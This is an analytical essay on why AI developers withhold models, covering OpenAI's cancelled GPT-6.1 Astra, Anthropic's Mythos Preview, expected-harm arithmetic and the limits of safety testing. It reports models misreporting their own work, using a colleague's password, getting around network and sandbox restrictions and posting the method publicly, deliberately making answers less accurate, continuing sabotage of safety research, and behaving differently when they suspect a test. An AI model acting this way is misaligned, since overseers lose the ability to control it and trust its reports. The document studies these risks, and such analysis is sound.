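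The real danger is much smaller than these percentages, though the number of attempts still matters. If the model makes some of its errors every time, as thezvi noted it might, more attempts will not remove them. Even with a correct protocol, the laboratory work can fail. Most people who might want to cause such harm never try, and thezvi expects those who do to give themselves away. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's classifiers, which should block most requests of this kind on a model it sells.

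The restriction may still have made little difference to this rating, which was the same in February. Finding out would require assessing a model under the conditions in which people will use it. Anthropic's August rating is better evidence about open access than its April one, because Claude Fable 5 was on general sale by August. But the August rating applies only to open access with safeguards.

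OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient has the same limit. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to give only a small, separately approved group access to a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Its decision to sell the ordinary version is little evidence of whether the more permissive one would be safe for the public.

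### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model too unreliable to sell

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help. It planned to release the model in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and gave no new release date, according to *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Most public information about the reasons comes from the *Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

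The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, managed complex jobs by itself and showed less of what Jain called "laziness". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes this laziness as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Mother Jones describes it as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job.

The model had also become less honest about its own work. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI described this as deceptive behaviour. The model was also worse at keeping to the actions the user had authorised. It sometimes carried on with a project without asking, and the Indian newspaper Mint added that it relied on external tools when this was unsafe. None of these reports gives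 the frequency of these behaviours, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misled its users in one task out of fifty or one out of fifty thousand.

Jain presented the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets difficult. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks a model to update a sales database and the password doesn't work. A model that gives up easily will report the failure, but a more persistent one might search the company's files, find a colleague's password and finish the job. If training rewards finished jobs and the graders don't notice how the model got in, the model will learn to do this more often.

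The two faults also make each other worse. A user who learns that the model used a colleague's password can change the password and tell the model not to do it again, but if the model leaves this out of its report, the user sees a finished job and has no reason to check.

Jain said that OpenAI has an especially high bar for safety and alignment when it gives a model to users, and that GPT-6.1 Astra did not quite meet it. A higher bar for users makes sense because many of them can't watch a model as closely as its developer can. But having a higher bar for users doesn't mean the model was harmless inside the company.

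#### How it compared with the model already on sale

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, was not perfect either, but OpenAI judged it better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope in its safety overview. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to Futurum Group's report *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

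AISI's results were less favourable. It found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Mint noted that these attacks were simulated and reached no real systems. The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in hacking tests. OpenAI was willing to sell a model that sometimes exceeded its permissions in tests, so GPT-6.1 Astra must have fallen below a standard that allowed some bad behaviour. OpenAI has not said exactly what that standard is.

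#### Whether it had a catastrophic-risk rating

OpenAI does not appear to have published a catastrophic-risk rating for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, included one for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. The page shows only a selection of updates, so a rating may still exist.

It would be wrong to call GPT-6.1 Astra a low-risk model. OpenAI rated both its predecessor and its successor Critical in cybersecurity, so it very likely reached the same level. But OpenAI had already sold one Critical model with safeguards, so that rating alone would not have stopped the release. The reasons Jain gave were about honesty and permission.

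OpenAI usually reports on alignment and catastrophic risk separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users in a chapter on alignment, and the Preparedness Framework assessment in another chapter. In practice, the two overlap. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that a misaligned model with advanced cyber skills could do harm by itself, even without a malicious user. A habit of exceeding permissions that would be a nuisance in a model that formats spreadsheets is a security problem, possibly a severe one, in a model that can break into well-defended systems.

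#### Outside pressure and the replacement

Outside pressure may have led OpenAI to set a higher bar for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra than it otherwise would have. Three days before the news about the model, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said that the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A Senate hearing was also coming up.

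Such pressure doesn't mean the faults were invented. OpenAI also cancelled its new flagship model at an awkward time, just before its annual developer conference, where it had introduced new products in the past.

OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the version that exists after the long first stage of training and before the later stages that shape its behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI thought it could correct the faults in later training, without starting again. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has not fully solved the honesty problem. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

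The new model seems to lean towards asking permission before it acts. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. For tasks that should run without interruption, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check with the user before it does anything destructive or irreversible. Customers now have to decide how much persistence to ask for, which moves part of Jain's trade-off to them.

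GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first externally released OpenAI model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. So OpenAI shelved one model over its conduct and soon afterwards sold another with a higher danger rating than any before it. The company has not published figures that would let outsiders compare the two models' conduct. GPT-6.2 Astra may have behaved much better, or OpenAI may have become less strict in the weeks between the two decisions.

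### Computing power, cost and copying

A company can also withhold a model for reasons unrelated to safety. It may not have enough chips to serve everyone, or the model may cost too much to run. It may worry that rivals will copy the model, or it may want attention. Each of these reasons would lead a company to behave in certain ways, and one can compare that expected behavior with what happened with Mythos Preview.

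| Explanation | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Access for defenders first, then general sale of similar models with cyber safeguards | Came true |
| Scarce computing power | Limits on how much customers use the model, not on what they use it for | Failed: partners could use it only for cybersecurity |
| High serving cost | A high price, with access for anyone willing to pay it | Failed: the public could not buy access |
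| Copying by rivals | No access for large technology firms, and no general sale of similar models | Failed on both counts |
| Publicity | Claims that collapse when outsiders test them | Mostly failed: outside tests supported the claims about exploits, but most of the reported flaws remained unchecked |

The table somewhat overstates the support for the first explanation. Anthropic announced its plan in April, so even if it cared only about appearances, it could have made the prediction come true by following the plan.

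The other explanations are also hard to rule out completely, because a company can have several motives at once. A chip shortage, for example, can't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to security work, since this does little to save computing power. But if Anthropic could not have served millions of customers in April anyway, it gave up much less by withholding the model. The shortage would then have made a cautious decision easier without being the reason for it.

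The cost of running a model is a weak reason to withhold it altogether, because the developer can raise its price and let customers decide whether it is worth the money. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 therefore costs the customer $1.60 + $2.00 = $3.60. The same job costs $0.90 with GPT-6.2 Sol, the version for everyday work.

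Cost is unlikely to have kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, unless the model was far more expensive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the new models do better work with fewer output tokens, which is consistent with OpenAI having waited for a cheaper model. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, so it had been selling a model that cost more than three times as much on the same test.

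Fear of copying is a more plausible reason to withhold a model. Rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, a method known as distillation, but only if they have access to it. Yet Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some of the world's biggest technology firms, which are better equipped than almost anyone to copy it, and put Fable 5 on general sale about two months later. The sale of Fable 5 is stronger evidence against this motive than the firms' access, because Anthropic may have trusted its contracts with them to prevent copying.

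OpenAI faced the same danger with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation and sold the model. Copying might matter more for a model like Anthropic's "Model 2", which nobody outside the company can use.

### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

A model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive, and some people suspected from the start that Anthropic was exaggerating. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to impress investors. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

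thezvi took Anthropic's word for its claims and explained why. The company had publicly identified numerous flaws, and the biggest technology and cybersecurity firms were cooperating with it. If the claims had been false, he argued, the whole thing would have backfired quickly and obviously.

This is a good argument against outright invention, because the partners had the model and any one of them could have said that it didn't work. It is less convincing against exaggeration. Anthropic chose which findings to describe in public, and a partner that finds a dozen serious flaws has little reason to complain that the company led it to expect more.

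Another way to test the suspicion is to see whether smaller, cheaper models can reproduce the findings. If they can, attackers already had the same ability, and Anthropic protected very little by withholding Mythos Preview. But the test is too easy if the tester shows a small model only the faulty lines, because the tester has then already done most of the search. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and had to work out where to look.

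A fair test would also include the repaired version of the same code, because a model that reports a flaw in everything it reads will catch every real flaw but be useless to anyone who has to check its reports. The small model would also have to write a working exploit as well as recognise the flaw, because exploits were Anthropic's main worry.

The sceptics may be partly right, since Epoch AI was unsure whether Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The long list of flaws, the most striking part of the publicity, is therefore weak evidence that the model was special. The evidence on exploits is much stronger, so a small model that could find flaws but not exploit them would not undermine the case for withholding.

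Publicity explains the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra even less well. OpenAI had to tell customers that its next model had misled people about its own work, in the same week it was apologising for the break-ins in Australia. If OpenAI had wanted credit for its caution, it would probably have published the test results, but it offered little more than an interview. It might still have hoped to look responsible, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for slower AI development.

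Competitors' behaviour is some further evidence that Anthropic's fears about cyberattacks were not mere advertising. If they had been, a rival could have embarrassed Anthropic by selling an equally capable model without restrictions. Instead, OpenAI and Google also reserved their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users, as Futurum Group noted. The firm concluded that businesses can buy only models a step behind what the developers know is possible. It described the three companies' decisions as independent, but the companies watch each other closely, and OpenAI and Google may have copied "too dangerous for the public" as a sales pitch.

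## Why one disaster can outweigh good average behaviour

In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. The company also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both claims can be true because the harm a model does depends on how bad its failures are as well as how often it fails.

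Developers may have a reason to withhold a model that behaves very well on average, because one disaster can outweigh that good behaviour. Anthropic was mainly worried about cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to misuse, since one successful attack on a hospital network can do more damage than thousands of failed ones.

### The comparison with a mountain guide

Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in more remote and dangerous places.

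Anthropic thought capability raised the risk in three ways. A more capable model can do greater harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on aims it shouldn't have, especially if it is very good at breaking into computers. It often solves problems by methods its users wouldn't expect, which makes casual supervision harder. And because it usually works well, people give it more freedom and check on it less. thezvi likewise expected users to trust the model with more important work and supervise it less actively. Anthropic's staff had already given Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and stepped in less often.

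Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* took the comparison to mean that caution and capability tend to cancel out, which would leave the risk unchanged. Anthropic went further and judged that the risk had risen.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reject the mountaineering comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They argue that it treats software as a person and risk as something people choose. A client can stay off the mountain, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili see the public as more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. Anthropic's point about harm still holds, because a plane that flies further and in worse weather also needs a more reliable engine. But the objection does affect how much risk is acceptable, because a climber accepts danger in return for the climb, while a hospital that loses its records to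 somebody else's AI agent gets nothing in return.

### Measured rates and serious incidents

By most measures, Mythos Preview behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, cooperation with misuse and deceptive behaviour both fell by more than half, and the misbehaviour that remained was rare.

| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Gaining more access than intended, during training | About 0.2% of training episodes |
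| Getting around network restrictions, during training | Attempted in about 0.05% of episodes, successful in about 0.01% |
| Destructive actions in a simulated emergency | 0.3% of cases |
| Trying to get around restrictions, in staff use | Under 0.01% of responses |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour, in staff use | Under 0.0002% of responses, with no clear case in the final version |

The rates for staff use understate the risk per job, because a long job can take hundreds of responses. Suppose a job takes 500 responses and each has a 0.01% chance of including an attempt by the model to get around a restriction. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attempt during the job is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true share of jobs with an attempt is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the attempts probably cluster in certain jobs.

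Anthropic also recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, it found the answer to a question by a forbidden method and reasoned that its own answer should not be too accurate.

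Early versions of the model caused nearly all these incidents, including the most severe, and Anthropic believes it greatly improved the final version. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. None of the incidents was close to a catastrophe. The evidence that the model's failures could be much worse than those of earlier models therefore comes mainly from its capabilities, and less from damage it has done.

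Anthropic said that incidents increased mainly because the model was used more widely, and to a lesser extent because the early versions behaved worse. A model can therefore become safer per task while its users see more accidents in total.

### Expected harm

The relationship can be written as a formula:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × severity

Severity here is the average harm that remains from a failure after people have caught and repaired what they can. Weaker supervision therefore increases severity even if the model makes the same mistakes.

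Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 uses and each failure does one unit of harm. Model B fails only once in 100,000 uses, but each failure does 1,000 units of harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million uses | 100 | 10 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm in a million uses | 100 | 10,000 |

Model B fails a tenth as often as model A but does 100 times the expected harm per use. A test that only counts failures would rank B as safer. To match A's expected harm per use, B could fail only once in ten million uses. If customers trusted B enough to use it ten times as much as A, its total expected harm would be 1,000 times A's.

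Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on misalignment risk from Mythos Preview, applies this kind of reasoning to future models. If a much more capable model behaved similarly, the company would probably rate it as riskier, so safety measures have to improve faster than they have so far to keep the risk low. For example, if each new model's failures did ten times as much harm as the last model's, each model would have to fail a tenth as often for the expected harm to stay the same.

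Nobody has measured how much worse Mythos Preview's failures are than those of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's verdict rests on judgement.

#### What happens at scale

If a model is used ten million times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use happens ten times a day on average. At 10,000 uses a day, perhaps realistic for a small partner programme, it happens on average once every 100 days.

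The number of uses alone doesn't justify withholding the model, because the benefits grow with use as well as the harms. If each use does more good than harm on average, a thousand times as many uses will do a thousand times as much net good. Scale counts against release only if it makes the average use less beneficial or the failures harder to deal with.

General availability can admit malicious users, whom a partner programme mostly keeps out, so both the number of uses and the chance of harm per use rise. It can also let many failures happen at once, because all copies of a model have the same weights and tend to have the same faults. Security teams have time to investigate each break-in if a fault causes ten a day over a year. If a software update triggers all 3,650 on the same afternoon, the expected number for the year is unchanged, but there won't be enough people to repair the damage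 quickly.

Small-scale use also gives the developer a chance to find a fault before millions of people run into it, but this works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per use, then at ten million uses a day there is about a 97% chance of it happening at least once in a year. At 10,000 uses a day, the chance is under 0.4%, so the developer would almost certainly not see it that year.

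### Heavy-tailed harm

When harm is heavy-tailed, a few extreme events account for much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if the richest person in the world joined a group of 1,000 people, almost everyone else's money would be irrelevant to the group's average. Adding the tallest person in the world would barely change the average height, because height is not heavy-tailed.

Suppose that every failure of a model does at least one unit of harm, and that the chance of it doing more than *x* units is

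1 ÷ *x*¹·¹

Half of all failures then do less than about 1.9 units of harm, while the average failure does 11. Half of the expected harm comes from the roughly one failure in 2,000 that does more than 1,000 units. A tester who sees 200 failures has roughly a 90% chance of seeing none that bad. In that case, the tester's average will typically be less than half the true average, even if the testing was done correctly.

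An average over tests can therefore describe everyday behaviour accurately and still give very little information about expected harm. Nobody has shown that the harm from AI failures follows this curve, but the severity of Mythos Preview's workarounds seems to vary enormously. Most of the workarounds Anthropic detected achieved little, and many failed. Anthropic still thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme one could leave a permanent security hole or set up an unmonitored copy of the model.

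#### Failures too rare for the tests

Testers also have trouble estimating how often rare failures happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If one query in 100,000 made a model misbehave half the time and all others were harmless, a test with 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of including no dangerous queries. Ten million queries from the public would include about 100 dangerous ones and cause about 50 failures.

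Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each query, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would respond in the unwanted way, even if it had not yet done so, and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the risk among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

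That is useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about a disaster. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the public will send, and it predicts how likely a failure is but not how much harm it will do.

OpenAI researchers also had difficulty predicting rare behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than 1.7.

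Williams and colleagues put the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of uses. At ten million uses a day, misbehaviour just below that limit could happen almost 300 times a day. Their main forecasts also left out OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its business customers, where a model is more likely to have access to something valuable. They still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures.

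#### Good on average, worse in unusual situations

A model can improve on average while getting worse in a rare situation. In one outside test, which Verma and Tkeshelashvili attribute to AISI, Mythos Preview never sabotaged AI safety research when it began a task from scratch. The testers then had it take over tasks in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. The later of two tested versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When an early version continued the sabotage, its output often didn't match its written reasoning, which would make the sabotage harder to notice.

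This situation may almost never arise in practice, because another model or a person would first have to start the sabotage. Anthropic's risk update discusses a more general version of the problem. Testing would probably expose a model that pursued bad aims all the time. A model that pursued them only in response to an unusual trigger could easily pass, but it would do serious harm only if the trigger appeared when the model had the opportunity.

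Suppose the trigger appears in one use out of 100,000 and the opportunity in one out of 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100 million uses. If the trigger appears only when the opportunity does, they coincide once in 100,000 uses, which is 1,000 times as often. A tester who knew both rates exactly would therefore still not know how often they coincide. Anthropic expects such combinations to be rare, but sees some reason to think that triggers and opportunities may be related.

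### The asymmetry argument

These points lead to an argument for withholding a model whose average behaviour is good and whose risk of disaster is low:

1. A model's expected harm depends on the number of uses, the chance of failure and the severity of the failures.
2. As models become more capable, the severity of their worst failures can grow faster than the chance of failure falls.
3. Much of the expected harm then comes from failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary tests.
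4. Nobody can undo some of these failures, whereas a developer can end a delay whenever it likes.
5. Withholding the model prevents more expected harm than it causes, including the benefits that people lose.

If all five are true, the developer should withhold the model, at least for a time. The first three explain why a good average isn't enough. The fourth is a reason to err towards waiting, because the developer can still release the model later but may not be able to repair the damage from releasing it too early.

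Anthropic concluded that, with Mythos Preview, the severity of possible failures had grown faster than reliability. This is some evidence that such a shift can happen, but it was the developer's own judgement about harm that had not occurred. An earlier generation of models could have had the same problem without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's analysis only partly supports the claim about irreversible failures. The company thought it could reverse most of the harm from sabotaged safety research if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. But even one successful launch of an unmonitored copy of the model inside the company could have serious consequences, and monitoring after the fact is a poor defence against actions that nobody can undo. Irreversible failures aren't always disasters, though. If Mythos Preview copied its own weights to an outside computer, nobody could be sure of deleting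 every copy, but Anthropic thought the model was still unlikely to cause major harm as a result.

The last premise is the most controversial, and most objections to the argument are really objections to it.

#### Would it forbid every release?

Any sufficiently capable model might contribute to a disaster, and testing cannot reduce the chance to zero. If a small chance of disaster is enough to withhold a model, the same reasoning seems to rule out every new model, along with most new drugs and aircraft.

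Releasing a model can be worthwhile despite some risk of disaster, because release also has benefits. Suppose that each use of a model is worth one dollar more than it costs, and that the only danger is a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. Release is then worthwhile in expectation if the chance of disaster is below one in ten billion per use. At ten million uses a day, that allows about one such disaster every 1,000 days, which many people would find far too permissive. For a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage, the limit would be about one every 2,700 years.

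Anthropic's later decisions also show that a developer can take rare failures seriously and still release a model. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. The company nevertheless sold Mythos 5's sister model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

The objection does succeed against a developer that mentions a possible disaster without roughly estimating its probability, the damage and the benefit. Such a developer could use the same argument to justify withholding any model or none.

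#### Pascal's mugging

The calculation can also go wrong if there is no limit on severity. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward in return. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet.

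Arguments about AI can take the same form. Someone who thinks human extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives can multiply that number by a one-in-a-trillion chance that a model causes extinction, and get an expected loss of 10,000 lives. That would be enough to stop almost any product, although nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

One reply is that the same reasoning can also support release, because there may be a one-in-a-trillion chance that the model will prevent extinction, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic. Without evidence that one chance is larger than the other, the two calculations cancel out, and the decision has to rest on dangers that people can study.

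The argument for withholding Mythos Preview over the risk of cyberattacks easily passes this test, because it doesn't rely on a trillion-to-one event. The model had written working exploits, and criminals already attack hospitals and banks, so some of them would plausibly have used the model.

The misalignment version is more vulnerable to the objection because its probabilities are smaller and rest on less evidence, while the feared outcomes are larger. Redwood Research questioned how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could establish, but still thought models of this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. "Unlikely" might mean one chance in 100 or one in a million, and a model can be safe enough to sell even if the chance is far above one in a trillion. A developer can guard against the mugger's trick by checking whether its conclusion still holds when it counts only harms with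 a known route and a probability it can defend to within a factor of about ten.

#### Disasters caused by waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to arguments of this kind in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm even if the harm is unproven. Sunstein argued that both acting and not acting carry risks. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure it is safe, patients may die for lack of it. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. It seems to offer clear guidance only because people focus on one of the risks.

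Withholding an AI model can also contribute to disasters and cause irreversible harm. Mythos Preview could have found dangerous flaws in the software of thousands of companies that were not among Anthropic's partners. If attackers find one of these flaws first, for example in a water utility's control system, withholding the model will have contributed to a disaster. A model that speeds up medical research could also save people who would otherwise die during a delay. Releasing the model later would not bring them back, so the harm from waiting is sometimes as irreversible as the harm from release.

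Suppose that general availability would lead to medical advances that save 100,000 lives a year, so that a six-month delay would result in 50,000 more deaths. If release also carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, the expected death toll from the disaster is 10,000, and waiting would be a serious mistake. If the chance is 1%, the expected toll is 100,000, and waiting is better, provided that it removes the danger completely. If waiting only halves the 1% chance, it prevents 50,000 expected deaths, the same number that the delay causes. Anthropic describes the risk as "low", which could mean either 0.1% or 1%.

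Sunstein defended a narrower principle against catastrophic risks, including unlikely ones, provided people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves. Anthropic did something similar in April when it judged that the model's value, especially for cyber defence, justified giving it to partners despite its occasional recklessness. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

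The objection therefore removes the presumption that waiting is the safe choice. Withholding a model can still be justified when the disasters that might follow release are much worse, or much more probable, than those that might follow delay. How quickly the losses from waiting build up depends on how long the delay lasts and who still has access.

### When the argument succeeds

The argument justifies withholding a model if all of these conditions hold:

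- The developer can describe how the model would contribute to the disaster, and tests or incidents show that it has the necessary abilities.
- The expected harm exceeds the benefit even with a probability at the low end of what the evidence supports.
- Withholding the model removes a large part of the danger.
- The disasters that could result from waiting are smaller, less likely or easier to repair.
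- If the delay is temporary, something useful will happen in the meantime, such as repairs to vulnerable software or better safeguards.

For cyberattacks, Mythos Preview came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The comparison of harm with benefit was the least certain part, because nobody knew how many attacks would have succeeded or how many flaws other defenders would have found with the model.

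The misalignment argument for withholding the model was weaker, mainly because withholding it removed only part of the danger. Anthropic left outside use out of its misalignment assessment because it considered that risk very small under restricted access. The dangers it did assess, such as sabotaged safety research and unmonitored copies, came from the model's work inside Anthropic, which continued after the company decided not to sell the model.

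## How far a low rating can be trusted

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low". By August, it rated the misalignment risk from its newest models as "low", one step higher, mainly because it had become less sure of its reasoning.

A low rating is the conclusion of an argument that could be wrong. If the estimated risk is small enough, most of the real risk can come from that possibility.

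### The chance of a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, described this problem for disasters such as asteroid impacts and accidents in physics experiments. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million has estimated it on the assumption that the argument behind the figure is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

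where X is the catastrophe and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a million if the argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is unsound, and that there is a 1% chance of it being unsound. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. That is eleven times the expert's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

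| Assumption | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| As above | 11 in a million |
| Risk if sound is one in a billion, not one in a million | 10 in a million |
| Chance of being unsound is 0.1%, not 1% | 2 in a million |
| Chance of being unsound is 10%, not 1% | 101 in a million |

In this example, reducing the expert's own estimate a thousandfold makes almost no difference, but checking the argument better makes a large one.

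A 1% chance that an argument is seriously flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound because badly flawed papers can go unretracted. Some risk estimates are also lower than any human argument can justify. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at an Oxford conference put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the physics is far greater than that.

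An argument is sound in this sense if its background theory and its model of the particular problem are adequate and its calculations are correct. Anthropic's misalignment rating could fail in any of these three parts. The theory is roughly that an AI model with dangerous hidden aims would show signs of them. The model of the problem is a list of eight pathways to disaster. The calculation combines verbal ratings, so nobody can check it by redoing the arithmetic. If, for example, the three parts had a 95%, 90% and 99% chance of being right, each assuming the earlier ones were right, the argument would have about an 85% chance of being sound.

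thezvi is most critical of the list of pathways. Anthropic chose the eight dangers and then explained how it had dealt with each of them. He thinks this is little guide to how the company would cope with a danger it had not thought of.

Correcting for possible mistakes matters much less when the estimated risk is larger. If "low" means one chance in 100, and there is a 1% chance of a mistake that would put the risk at 5%, the total rises only from 1% to 1.04%. If "very low" means one in a million, the possible mistake could account for most of the risk. Anthropic doesn't give numbers for its ratings, so a reader can't tell how big the correction should be.

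### How much clean tests can show

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious failures is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that allows up to about 300 serious failures a day.

If a model completes every test run without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of runs. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

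The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks people will give the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters. After learning that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, or one in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests where a partner had left the internet connection open by mistake. An earlier Anthropic scan, covering about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, had found three, or one in 47,000. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often break-ins happen under the conditions that lead to them.

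Small details of a test can also change its results. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised other developers in November that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. The company warned that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers.

#### Models that suspect a test

Some models also reason about whether someone is testing them. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 did this at significant rates and did not always mention it in its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results on the tests it recognises are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, though the suspicion may not change its behaviour at all.

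Suppose the model recognised 9,000 of the 10,000 clean runs as tests. Only the other 1,000 would be informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures a day. Even a billion tests that the model recognised would not rule out the possibility that it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

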